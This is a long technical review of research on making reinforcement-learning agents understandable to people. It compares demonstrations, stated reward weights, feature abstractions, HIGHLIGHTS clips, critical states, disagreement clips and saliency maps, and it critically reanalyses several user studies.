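The first pair does at least as well as the second because expecting teaching is the best response to a teacher. The second does at least as well as the third because a teacher, by definition, changes their behaviour only in ways that help a literal learner. The third does at least as well as the fourth because literal interpretation is the best response to ordinary behaviour. The robot on the two-patch map does not meet the definition of a teacher, since its detour makes a literal observer's conclusion worse.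 The proof therefore gives no guarantee for an agent that misjudges how its observer reasons.

Milli and Dragan then tested both kinds of learner on the coloured-tile paths from 2016. Even when people were trying to teach, the learner that expected teaching did slightly worse than the literal one, though not significantly. One reason is that people teach inconsistently. The teaching model described only 70 per cent of the would-be teachers better than the ordinary model did. In simulations with that mixture of people, the accuracy of the learner that expected teaching fell to 90 per cent. It was still more accurate than the literal learner, so inconsistent teaching explains only part of the result. A computer agent would follow its own teaching model consistently, but it would still have to guess how a person interprets its actions.

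Exaggeration can also make observers doubt that they understand the agent. Dragan and Srinivasa tested seven versions of a movement, from a direct reach to a very wide swing, with 297 usable responses. Legibility rose at first and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people each saw the first half of the direct reach, a moderate swing or the widest swing. Those who saw the widest swing were less confident about the goal than those who saw the moderate one, and more inclined to believe that the robot was heading for neither object (p < 0.001). *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) likewise notes that a planner can keep increasing legibility by accepting a less efficient plan, but almost always has to balance the two.

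An agent could tell the observer which demonstrations it has altered. In the 2018 experiment, telling people that a path was a lesson seemed to help them a little, even when the demonstrator had only been doing the task. The theory predicts that believing this wrongly would do harm, but Ho and colleagues found no significant difference between teaching paths and ordinary paths in how much the instruction helped. The observers may have watched more carefully instead of working out why a teacher would have chosen that path.

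## Demonstrations compared with stating the reward weights

An agent that can tell its observer which demonstrations it has altered can also state its reward weights directly. The delivery robot could do this in one line: −3 for crossing mud, +3.5 for recharging and −1 for each step. This would give the observer the exact weights, whereas the one-patch demonstration only narrows them to a wedge of possible values.

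If the agent states its reward weights, it needs no model of what the observer expects, and the observer has no example to copy or misread. Stating the weights would also prevent the mistakes about their signs that Lee found after the 2024 lessons. An engineer with a planning program could enter the weights and get an exact prediction for any map. But most observers have no such program and have to work out the best route in their heads.

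An agent's reward weights are also useful to people who want to correct it. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Sanneman and Shah planned a series of experiments with these people in mind. An agent still learning what someone wants would explain the reward function it has inferred so far, so that the person could see what is missing and teach that part.

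*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares two ways for a robot arm to reveal which part of a task it does not understand. The arm either performed the movement that its current reward function favoured or named the part. Participants then guided the arm by hand to teach it that part. They tended to report less workload after watching the movement, but this was only a trend, and the task was easy for everyone.

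### Experiments in which stated weights did best

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah sorted explanations by the kind of information they give and compared a broad range of them, including stated weights, demonstrations, and abstractions that group related features. They used two domains, one with waypoints and one with a grid, and varied the number of features in the reward function.

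Lee's thesis describes their tests of understanding, in which participants predicted the agent's behaviour, judged what it would prefer, picked out the features that mattered and explained its decisions in their own words.

Participants understood less and reported a higher workload when there were more features. Stated weights worked well regardless of the number of features. According to Lee, they gave the best results both on the tests and in participants' ratings, outperforming demonstrations chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that shows moments when the choice of action matters most.

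Complete or nearly complete information about the reward was associated with a higher workload. Abstractions supported understanding better than every other approach except stating the reward weights. When the reward had many features, abstractions were also associated with a lower workload and better ratings.

In the doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) reports further experiments that varied how many tasks a person had to do at once and how many agents shared the work. Together, the experiments suggest that complete information requires extra effort from people. Abstractions are a promising compromise, but Sanneman found that they have to suit the domain and the person.

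### Grouping features to save effort

Sanneman and Shah's earlier abstractions were groups that people had put together by hand. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generated them automatically. If X stands for the features, Y for the reward and Z for the group that a case belongs to, their method looks for the grouping that achieves the

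maximum of I(Y; Z) − β · I(X; Z)

I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. The first term favours groups that give more information about the reward. The second, which Sanneman and colleagues call complexity, penalises groups that preserve more detail about the features. A larger β gives fewer, coarser groups.

They measure what the observer loses as distortion. This is the average squared error of someone who knows only which group a case belongs to and guesses the group's average reward. For example, take four equally likely squares with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, −0.6 and −0.8:

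| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| All four squares together | 0 bits | 0.573 |
| The two good squares together, the two bad ones together | 1 bit | 0.010 |
| One good and one bad square in each group (0.9 with −0.6, 0.7 with −0.8) | 1 bit | 0.563 |
| Each square separately | 2 bits | 0 |

The grouping by reward conveys almost all the information with half the detail. The mixed grouping is as complex as the grouping by reward but hardly better than giving no information.

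Sanneman and colleagues tested such groupings on a grid of 25 squares, each with a reward between −1 and +1. In one version, the reward fell steadily with distance from the best square, and in the other it was random. Participants saw a coloured map with one to eight regions. Some maps grouped the squares by row or column instead of by reward. The analysis covered 45 of the 51 participants.

Participants first ranked a set of features by how much the agent valued them. The score is the number of ordered pairs of features that the participant's ranking shares with the true one, divided by the number of distinct ordered pairs in the two rankings combined. If someone ranked the delivery robot's weights by size and put mud above recharging, the two rankings would share two of four distinct pairs, for a score of 0.5.

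Participants also drew the path they thought best. Each path's score is 1 minus the ratio of its regret to the regret of the worst possible path, so the best path scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

| Correlation | Steady rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion with ranking score | −0.97 | −0.83 |
| Distortion with path score | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Complexity with workload | 0.23 (p = 0.13) | 0.53 |

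The correlations with distortion are strong partly because some maps in the experiment had little to do with the reward, and nobody can plan well from those. The workload result is less obvious and more useful to someone designing an explanation, but when Sanneman and colleagues analysed each grid separately, it was significant only for random rewards.

Sanneman and colleagues repeated the experiment with a reward that depended on colour. Participants had to plan a route through a grid to collect the most valuable coloured samples. Distortion was again associated with worse rankings, but no longer significantly with path quality. The researchers suspect that the pictures of the colour groups were too complicated. Participants had to look up each sample's value before they could plan, whereas the map in the first experiment showed the rewards on the squares themselves.

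An observer can therefore know what an agent values without knowing what it will do. In the thesis, Sanneman found a similar division through a factor analysis of four measures of agreement between a person's reward function and an agent's. The analysis produced two components, one for the features and their weights and one for the resulting behaviour. Stated weights give an observer the features and weights directly, but the observer still has to work out the behaviour.

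### Weights, lessons or both

The 2022 results led Lee to test whether stating the weights would also work better than the closed-loop lessons, which combine demonstrations with tests, corrections and remedial teaching. He divided the participants into three groups of 68. The first group read the weights, as numbers and as a bar chart, and went straight to the final questions and test. The second went through the full closed-loop lessons, and the third received both the weights and the lessons. The weights stayed on the screen for both groups that received them, so participants did not have to remember them.

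| | Weights only | Full loop | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, delivery | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Regret, skateboard | 1.07 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Regret, both domains | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Rated usability (out of 5) | 3.76 | 3.25 | 3.22 |
| Rated attention (out of 5) | 4.16 | 4.22 | 4.46 |
| Rated understanding (out of 5) | 4.21 | 3.65 | 4.19 |

Across both domains, people given only the weights predicted the agent significantly worse than either of the other groups (p < 0.001). In the delivery domain alone, they did significantly worse than the group that received both (p = 0.005), but their difference from the full-loop group was less certain (p = 0.08).

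Adding the weights to the loop made no significant difference to regret, but participants who received both the weights and the loop rated the benefit of each demonstration or test higher, at 3.77 out of 5 compared with 3.23 for the loop alone (p = 0.001). Some of the information was redundant for them, and one participant said of a demonstration, "I already knew to avoid the yellow square."

The two domains look further apart in the table than they really are. Because Lee scaled each set of weights to length one, an ordinary step costs 0.21 in the delivery domain but 0.72 in the skateboard domain, and the same mistake counts for more than three times as much. Converted back into ordinary steps, the average losses per map are as follows:

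| | Weights only | Full loop | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 1.2 steps | 0.8 steps | 0.6 steps |
| Skateboard | 1.5 steps | 0.5 steps | 0.4 steps |

In the converted figures, the loop's advantage over stated weights is still more than twice as large in the skateboard domain, at about one step compared with less than half a step. In the raw figures, it appears eight times as large. Lee concludes that weights alone are less adequate in more complex domains, and the converted figures support a weaker version of that claim.

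In a later journal article, *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2025) study the two kinds of explanation in combination.

### Three known weights and a path that is still hard to find

Each move in the skateboard domain carries a penalty of 1. The bonus for riding the skateboard reduces the penalty to 0.175, and the bonus for following a marked path reduces it to 0.5125. A participant who reads these numbers knows the full reward function.

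Suppose the goal lies five squares to the right of the agent. The skateboard is three squares above the agent, and the marked path runs along the row below the agent. The map is invented, and a move can earn only one of the two bonuses. To use the path, the agent steps down, goes along it and steps up at the end. To use the skateboard, it walks three squares up, then rides three down and five across. The last column of the table shows what happens if the goal is one square closer.

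| Route | Cost with the goal five squares away | Cost with the goal four squares away |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 5 × 1 = 5.00 | 4 × 1 = 4.00 |
| Use the marked path | 2 × 1 + 5 × 0.5125 = 4.56 | 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5125 = 4.05 |
| Fetch the skateboard | 3 × 1 + 8 × 0.175 = 4.40 | 3 × 1 + 7 × 0.175 = 4.23 |

The agent makes eleven moves to reach a goal five squares away. If the goal is one square closer, the order of the three routes reverses. This reversal is not obvious from the list of weights, so the observer has to think of all three routes, count the moves of each kind, calculate each route's total, and repeat this for the next map. A pair of demonstrations on these two maps would show where the agent's behaviour changes.

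The people who had only the weights must have made some larger mistakes than misjudging close calls like these. Even the worst of the three routes earns only 0.60 less reward than the best on the first map and 0.23 less on the second, whereas their average loss was about 1.5. If the skateboard is one square behind the agent and the goal is seven squares ahead, fetching the skateboard and riding it to the goal gives a reward of −(1 + 8 × 0.175) = −2.4, and walking gives −7. An observer who dismisses the skateboard because it lies in the wrong direction loses 4.6.

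Methods that teach by demonstration also assume that an observer who has learned the weights can plan with them. Lee acknowledges that this result counts against that assumption. The demonstrations may have helped both by conveying the weights and by showing finished plans.

People can struggle with a full set of weights even when they don't have to plan and only need to multiply and add. Lee cites a study in which people saw a formula that estimated the selling prices of apartments. Those who saw every detail of a version with eight features were the worst at working out what the formula would predict, and their own price estimates were less accurate than those of people who saw a version with two features. The researchers suspected information overload.

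Overload is a less likely explanation for Lee's result, because his participants had only three weights and could see them throughout the test. It would matter more for an agent with ten or twenty features, where Sanneman and Shah's abstractions might help. However, they found that stated weights remained effective as the number of features grew. The apartment study gives reason to doubt that this is true for every kind of prediction.

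Stated rewards seem to be enough when the observer doesn't have to find the path. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, gave 15 people a table of the rewards for a robot's actions and asked which of three videos matched it. The tasks involved carrying a suitcase, stacking blocks and driving a passenger in an electric car. Participants chose the right video 91 per cent of the time. They did about as well when they saw the robot's goal instead of its rewards (93 per cent).

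Picking the best of three finished plans is much easier than drawing one on an empty map. Participants had also first watched a video that added up the rewards from a sample table as the robot acted, a worked example that Lee's weights-only group did not have. A separate group of 15 people watched a behaviour and wrote a table of rewards meant to produce it. Only 47 per cent of their tables did. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary and note that they chose simple tasks with no element of chance.

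### How fair the comparison was

Lee's participants in the full loop had practised drawing paths before the final test, whereas those given only the weights drew their first path in the test itself. One of them suggested, "Maybe an example puzzle with optimal moves demonstrated." A fairer comparison group would have received the weights and then practised on the same maps with corrections, but no demonstrations.

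In the first closed-loop experiment by Lee and colleagues, people who saw only demonstrations had an average regret of 0.42, compared with 0.66 for people in the other experiment who had only the weights. Practice at drawing paths can't explain this difference, because neither group had any. But chance or differences between the participants might, since Lee and colleagues did not assign people at random between the two experiments or test this difference. The demonstration group also had far more material to study than the other group, which only read a page of numbers.

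The full-loop group has 68 members and an average regret of 0.24 in both experiments. In his thesis, Lee presents the results of the two experiments in tables with five conditions, although each experiment had three. The simplest explanation is that he used the data from one full-loop group twice.

If so, he recruited that group before the other two and did not assign people to it at random. The group would also lack the two people Lee excluded from the first experiment. The comparison between weights alone and weights with the loop does not depend on this group, and it is the cleanest in the experiment because everyone in it saw the same numbers on the screen. Adding the lessons reduced regret by two thirds, from 0.66 to 0.22.

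The evidence is weaker on whether the weights add anything to a complete lesson, which would tell us most about their value. That comparison depends on the difference between 0.24 and 0.22, and one of those figures probably comes from the earlier experiment. Regret was also low enough in both groups to leave little room for improvement.

Sanneman and Shah found that stated weights did better than demonstrations chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, which need not reveal how the agent trades one feature against another. Lee found that stated weights did worse than a lesson with tests and remedial teaching. These findings don't directly contradict each other, since both would hold if the lesson teaches best, stated weights come next and HIGHLIGHTS comes last, but no one has tested all three in the same domain.

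The two studies also measured different things. Several of Sanneman and Shah's questions favoured participants who were shown the weights, because they could read off which features matter and which of two features the agent values more. In Lee's test, participants only drew paths. Sanneman and Shah's questions may be more relevant to someone who wants to correct the agent's values, but a pedestrian who has to keep out of the robot's way is better served by an explanation that does well on Lee's test.

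The number of features also doesn't fully capture how hard a reward function is to understand. Sanneman and Shah used it to define complexity, but both of Lee's domains have three features, and people found the skateboard domain harder than the other on almost every measure. He suggests that difficulty also depends on how strongly the features interact and how finely balanced the choices are.

### Felt and tested understanding

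People who had only the weights were nevertheless the most satisfied. They rated their understanding at 4.21 out of 5, against 3.65 for people who went through the full loop (p < 0.001), and found their form of teaching easier to use. The mismatch was widest in the skateboard domain:

| Skateboard domain | Weights only | Full loop | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated understanding (out of 5) | 4.28 | 3.29 | 4.03 |
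| Regret | 1.07 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The weights-only group rated its understanding slightly higher in the skateboard domain than in the delivery domain (4.15), although it lost more reward per map. The other two groups felt less sure there, as one would expect.

Participants gave these ratings before the final test. Those who saw only the weights had not yet tried to predict anything, so they could judge only whether they understood the page, and a list of three labelled numbers is easy to understand. People in the full loop had already seen the agent do something they did not expect, usually several times. Lee suspects the ratings would have changed if he had asked again after the test.

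The difference in ratings therefore reflects what each group experienced as well as how much it learned. The difference still matters in practice, because an observer who feels sure they understand the agent has little reason to keep learning. The owner of a delivery robot might read its weights, find them perfectly clear and never discover that the robot will take a route they did not expect. Lee recommends tests for this reason.

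In the study by Rani and colleagues, people's impressions were wrong in the other direction. Four out of five participants said predicting behaviour from rewards was harder than predicting it from goals, yet they did almost equally well with both. They also took about as long with each, and their reported workload did not differ significantly.

Lee's participants who received both the weights and the lessons rated their understanding at 4.19, almost as high as those who received only the weights. Their confidence was better founded, since they predicted the agent's paths with a third of the regret. They went through the same tests and corrections as the full-loop group, so failing a test did not by itself keep confidence low.

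## Demonstrations compared with clips of important moments

Stated weights and demonstrations chosen for a modelled observer both require a reward function that breaks down into a few features. A simpler approach is to let the agent act, score each moment by how much the agent's choice mattered, and show clips of the highest-scoring moments. This requires neither the features nor a model of the observer. HIGHLIGHTS is the best-known method of this kind. It did worse than stated weights in Sanneman and Shah's tests, but it is still a common point of comparison, as in the user study of *From Actions to Words* (2025).

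### Scoring a moment by the cost of a mistake

Many agents learn action values Q(s, a), which estimate the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) call a state critical if the value of the best action exceeds the average value of the available actions by more than a chosen threshold. Choosing an action at random in such a state would be much worse than choosing the best one.

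The action values below are invented for the delivery robot, which loses 1 for each step and 3 for crossing mud. On this map it also passes an open stairwell. If it fell, it would lose 50 and the trip would end.

| Situation | Ahead | Aside | Back | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | −3 | (wall) | −5 | 2 | 1 |
| Fork at the mud | −8 (through mud) | −7 (detour) | −9 | 2 | 1 |
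| Stairwell, first square | −4 | −51 (fall) | −6 | 47 | 16.3 |
| Stairwell, second square | −3 | −51 (fall) | −5 | 48 | 16.7 |

Suppose a summary has room for two clips and already shows the fork and the first stairwell square. When the robot reaches the second stairwell square, HIGHLIGHTS compares that square's score, 48, with the lowest score in the summary, which is the fork's score of 2. The new clip replaces the fork's clip, so both clips now show the stairwell.

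HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, Amir and Amir's extension, avoids this repetition by comparing each new state with the most similar one in the summary. The second stairwell square therefore replaces the first, and the fork stays in the summary.

### Important moments that reveal no trade-off

One observer may think that the robot gets no penalty for crossing mud, and another that the penalty is as large as the one for taking twenty steps. Both expect the robot to walk past the stairwell, as would anyone who assumes that it is trying to avoid a fall. They therefore learn nothing about mud from the clips with the highest scores.

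The fork scores no higher than an empty corridor, where the robot's only possible mistake is to turn back. But the detour at the fork, like the one-patch demonstration, rules out most of the reward weights an observer might consider.

This mismatch is common, because a choice reveals a trade-off most precisely when the options are almost equally good. Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm selected such a point as the start of a demonstration. A rule that selects moments with large gaps in value between options tends to miss these points, although some moments, such as a dangerously tight merge, can be both important and revealing.

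*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes similar cases in Pac-Man. The most important states had Pac-Man right next to the food when the agent's task was to eat, and close to a ghost when its task was to hunt. Almost any competent player would eat food in the next square.

A clip of the stairwell can still be useful because a badly trained robot might fall. Such clips help an observer judge whether the agent can do its task, whereas the IRL methods assume that it acts optimally.

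### Why the simpler rules suit large environments

In a video game, Lee's counterfactual method could require training a new agent for each belief it samples, whereas HIGHLIGHTS needs only the existing agent's action values and picks clips while that agent plays. The rule for critical states also works with neural networks. Huang and colleagues applied it to a simulated car with continuous steering by dividing the steering range into 200 actions.

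However, both rules depend on the agent's own estimates. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poorly trained agent may not recognise a state that people would consider important. They also note that the gap in estimated value between the best and worst actions may mean little when there are many possible actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one.

Identifying critical states also requires a suitable training method. Huang and colleagues rewarded their agents for acting as randomly as possible wherever the choice made little difference. They warn that without this reward, an agent may settle on one action in each state, so that every state looks critical.

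### Choosing the better player

Amir and Amir tested whether clips help people recognise the better of two agents. They trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, after which the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. In the first experiment, 40 people compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf, earning a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice. They saw five clips of each agent, taken from the start of play, taken at random moments or chosen by HIGHLIGHTS.

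The odds of choosing the better player were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. For example, if participants chose correctly 60 per cent of the time with random clips, they would choose correctly 78 per cent of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. Clips from the start were misleading because the best player took more risks early on, which led some participants to expect it to lose.

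A second experiment with 48 people confirmed the advantage over random clips, with odds 3.1 times as high (p < 0.001). It also tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which did better than the basic version on the hardest pair, the two weaker players (odds 4.2 times as high, p = 0.007). Participants often explained this choice by saying that one clip showed the weakest player being eaten. Because a single clip can decide such a comparison, Amir and Amir suggest that summaries should also show how often each situation occurs.

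Participants' confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. In the second experiment, they chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident.

### Deciding when to take over

Huang and colleagues measured whether people knew when to take control from an agent. Their first study used Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. They divided 72 people into six groups. One group read only that the agent won 95 per cent of its games. The other five groups saw sets of critical states that the researchers had put together by hand, and four of these sets had a deliberate flaw.

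People who saw the agent make a wrong move in a critical state trusted it much less (p < 0.0001). People should infer from a missing critical state that the agent does not treat the situation as dangerous, but its absence did not significantly lower their trust. Even after seeing the agent act correctly, almost half of the participants took over in a similar state.

The second study compared two trained driving policies. The first crashed about once every 700 time steps and the second once every 640, but the second also failed in a few simple situations that the first could handle. Sixty people saw both policies in one of three ways: ten critical states, ten random states or a minute of continuous driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine new situations, seven of them critical.

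Only people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). They also rated their trust in the worse policy lower, but that difference was not significant. The takeover result combines all seven critical situations, so it shows that people trusted the worse policy less, but not that they knew where it would fail.

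### Common, rare, good and bad moments

A summary made only of high-stakes moments may give a distorted picture of an agent. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, proposed several other reasons to show a moment:

- Frequency: the agent meets the situation very often or very rarely.
- Certainty: it almost always takes the same action there, or it varies widely.
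- Value: the state is at least as good as any state that can follow it (a maximum), or at least as bad (a minimum).
- Sequence: the clip follows the agent's likely path from a minimum to a maximum.

One study tested 11 kinds of summary with three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. One agent played well, one detected cars from too far away and became overcautious, and one had such a large penalty for drowning that it never crossed the river. The analysis covered 77 of 82 participants, who each saw six kinds of summary and believed that the players were human.

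Participants rated whether each of the three agents could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. The table shows how far the agents' relative ratings differed from their actual results, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the largest possible difference).

| Clips shown | Can reach advanced levels | Needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
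| Half frequent, half rare | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Half maxima, half minima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| One clip of each of six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence from a minimum to a maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Mixing opposites worked better than showing either extreme alone, but combining all six kinds confused participants and left them the least confident. Participants shown a single sequence did well on both questions and were the most confident. Sequeira and Gervasio do not report whether the differences in this table are statistically significant. They conclude that no single kind of summary suits every agent. None of the summaries revealed that the third agent's main problem was the river, and participants thought the agent needed practice everywhere.

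### Clips where two agents disagree

Summarizing each agent separately can also make two agents look more alike than they are. Two good driving agents will both brake for a pedestrian, so clips of that moment won't help a buyer choose between them. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) therefore select moments when the two agents would act differently.

The algorithm has one agent play and checks at every step which action the other would choose. When their choices differ, the second agent takes over for a few steps. The algorithm then returns to the state where they disagreed, and the first agent continues playing. The algorithm later repeats the process with the roles reversed.

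To rank the disagreements, the method scales each agent's values to between 0 and 1, adds both agents' values for the state where each path ends, and takes the difference between the two totals. If one path ends in a state that the agents value at 0.9 and 0.8, and the other in a state they value at 0.4 and 0.5, the disagreement scores 1.7 − 0.9 = 0.8. If two cars overtake on different sides and end up in equally good positions, the disagreement scores zero, even if each agent assigned a very low value to the other's choice.

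In the first experiment, 74 people compared three Frogger agents with average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. One of the two conditions used HIGHLIGHTS clips, chosen by the gap between the best and second-best actions. This variant of HIGHLIGHTS came from a study by Huber and colleagues that added heat maps to clips. People who saw these clips struggled to identify the better agent. Some thought the best one was indecisive, probably because one clip showed it jumping back and forth between logs. People who saw disagreements between the agents did significantly better on all three pairs.

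The second experiment asked 45 people which of two simulated cars showed more of a trait, such as keeping its distance. The correct answers came from the cars' reward functions, so this experiment comes closer to testing whether people can tell what an agent values. Participants did significantly better with disagreement clips for one pair of cars (p = 0.014), but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. On one question about the other pair, they did better with HIGHLIGHTS clips, though not significantly.

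The disagreement clips showed both agents on one screen, starting from the same state, while the HIGHLIGHTS clips were separate videos. The side-by-side display may therefore account for some of the benefit.

### Judging whether an update helped

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied whether people can tell if an agent has improved after they correct it. An agent may fix the mistake a person pointed out but get worse elsewhere. The study always used side-by-side clips and varied only the situation shown.

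The agent moved through a grid and collected coloured balls. It earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for each step. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and marked the actions they would have changed. The system then chose a new policy from a small bank of trained ones, based on which agreed best with all their corrections so far.

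Solomon and colleagues recruited 308 people and analysed the results of 280, in four groups:

- The control group (69 people) read that the agent had changed and automatically received the new policy.
- The same-board group (62) saw the old and new policies on the board where they had given feedback.
- The random-board group (76) saw both on a board drawn from a set of 18.
- The salient-contrast group (73) saw both on the board where their scores differed most.

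The last three groups then chose which policy to keep. Everyone knew that an update could make the agent worse.

Salient contrasts helped people most in choosing the policy with the higher average score across the 18 boards. The group that saw them did significantly better than the same-board group (p = 0.003) and the random-board group (p < 0.0001). It also did significantly better than the control group, which made no choices and serves as a baseline for accepting every update, since 65 per cent of updates improved the average score.

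The same-board group was best at judging whether the update had helped on that particular board. The difference between the two groups depended on whether the update was good or bad:

| Correct choices | Same board | Salient contrast | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful updates, judged on the feedback board | 89.8% | 77.7% | 0.004 |
| Harmful updates, judged across 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% | 0.0002 |

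People who saw only the original board therefore accepted most of the harmful updates. Yet they rated the clips higher for showing the effect of their feedback (5.06 against 4.55 out of 7, p = 0.042). Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups that saw clips.

After the last round, the salient-contrast group's agents averaged 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group (p = 0.037) and 8.11 for the control group (p < 0.0001). Participants then decided whether they or the agent should play a round for a bonus. The salient-contrast group relied on the agent most often, but the difference was significant only against the random-board group (p = 0.02, one-sided test). The salient-contrast group was also the only one in which people who relied on the agent had significantly better agents than those who did not.

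The p-values for the choices between policies are probably too low. The test that Solomon and colleagues used can't produce a statistic above 4,526 when it compares 62 people with 73, but they report 24,771. They must have counted every choice separately, although choices made by the same person are not independent. The gap of 31 percentage points on harmful updates is still large.

A more practical difficulty is that the system used the true point values to find the most revealing board. If a system had an exact measure of what its user wanted, it could reject harmful updates without asking. Otherwise it would have to look for differences in behaviour, and the study did not test how well that works. Showing the board with the largest contrast can also mislead the user, for example if an update helps slightly on most boards but fails badly on one.

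### No direct test against counterfactual selection

No published experiment seems to have compared HIGHLIGHTS or critical states with demonstrations chosen to contradict the observer's expectations. Saulières (2026) notes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers work up to 2024, that the field has no unified way of comparing methods. Only 55 of the 238 works the survey places directly in the field included a user study.

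Results from separate studies can't fill this gap, because the studies measured different things. In this section's clip experiments, participants picked the better agent, decided when to take over, or judged an agent's strengths and traits, whereas Lee's participants had to predict the exact path of an agent that always acted optimally.

Clips of disagreement come closest to Lee's counterfactual method. If the second agent followed the policy that the observer expects, Amitai and Amir's algorithm would also look for places where the first agent departs from those expectations. But it would rank those places by how much reward is at stake, which is only one point at the fork in the mud. Lee's method ranks them by how many false beliefs they rule out.

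## Demonstrations compared with heat maps and written explanations

Clips and demonstrations show what an agent does, but two agents can behave alike for different reasons. Suppose every mud patch on the delivery robot's training maps had a warning post beside it. One robot might have learned to go around mud and another to go around posts, and no observer could tell them apart by watching demonstrations on those maps. A heat map, also called a saliency map, can reveal this difference by colouring the parts of the agent's input that affect its choice of action.

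### What a heat map measures

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small part of the screen and record how much the agent's output changes:

brightness = ½ ‖output for the original screen − output for the blurred screen‖²

The network outputs one score for each action. Suppose the delivery robot reaches the fork at the mud, and its network gives the straight route a score of 1 and the detour a score of 3. Blurring the mud changes the scores to 4 and 2, which are differences of 3 and 1, so the mud's brightness is ½(9 + 1) = 5. If blurring an ordinary floor tile changes each score by only 0.1, the tile's brightness is 0.01, and it looks dark next to the mud on the heat map.

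The formula squares the changes, so it discards their direction. A robot attracted to mud could produce the same bright patch. The map also doesn't show how many extra steps the robot would take to avoid mud. The mud would be bright whether the robot treats a crossing as three extra steps or twenty, and the observer can't convert brightness into steps.

Heat maps are better than demonstrations at exposing agents that succeed for the wrong reasons. Greydanus and his co-authors added coloured pixels to the top of the screen in several Atari games to show the move an expert would make. They trained one agent with these hints and a control agent with random pixels in the same place. Both played well, and nobody could tell them apart by watching.

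Thirty-one students watched the two agents play Breakout, first without heat maps and then with them. Each time, they were asked which agent had the more robust strategy. The share who chose the control agent rose from 35.5 to 58.1 per cent, while the share who chose the agent that relied on hints fell from 48.4 to 25.8 per cent. Part of the change may come from watching the agents a second time, since no group watched the plain clips twice. However, 67.7 per cent correctly named the hint pixels as the main source of information for the agent that relied on them.

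Inferring a strategy from a heat map is risky. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and good agents often open a tunnel through the wall. The tunnel can be bright on the heat map, which suggests that the agent aims at it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested this by moving the tunnel. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the bright region should have followed the tunnel, but it did not.

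Atrey and her co-authors also went through 11 papers and collected 46 claims about agents that researchers had based on heat maps. Only three had further experimental support. They recommend treating a heat map as a source of hypotheses to test by changing the game. For the delivery robot, such a test could be another demonstration, on a map with mud but no warning post.

### Heat maps added to clips

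In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether heat maps help people who are already watching clips of an agent. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One played for the normal score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one had an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. The 133 participants saw clips chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV for their importance, and half of each group saw heat maps overlaid on the clips.

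Participants first picked the objects that mattered most to each agent, gaining points for right choices and losing points for wrong ones. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose the better player.

| Clips shown | Points for picking objects | Better player chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random, with heat maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with heat maps | 2.55 | 71% |

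The choice of clips mattered more than the heat maps. Without heat maps, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved performance on both tasks (p = 0.008 and p = 0.014). Heat maps did not significantly change performance on either task, although they may have helped people who saw random clips choose the better player (p = 0.062).

With random clips, heat maps may have made people worse at picking objects. Huber and colleagues used one-sided tests, which could only detect an improvement, and this comparison gave p = 0.965. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.07, which is weak evidence of harm.

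Participants also described each agent's strategy in their own words. Among those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, descriptions scored somewhat higher with heat maps than without (2.13 against 1.50, p = 0.088). The heat maps mainly helped people notice that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man, while the clips did more to reveal the agents' goals.

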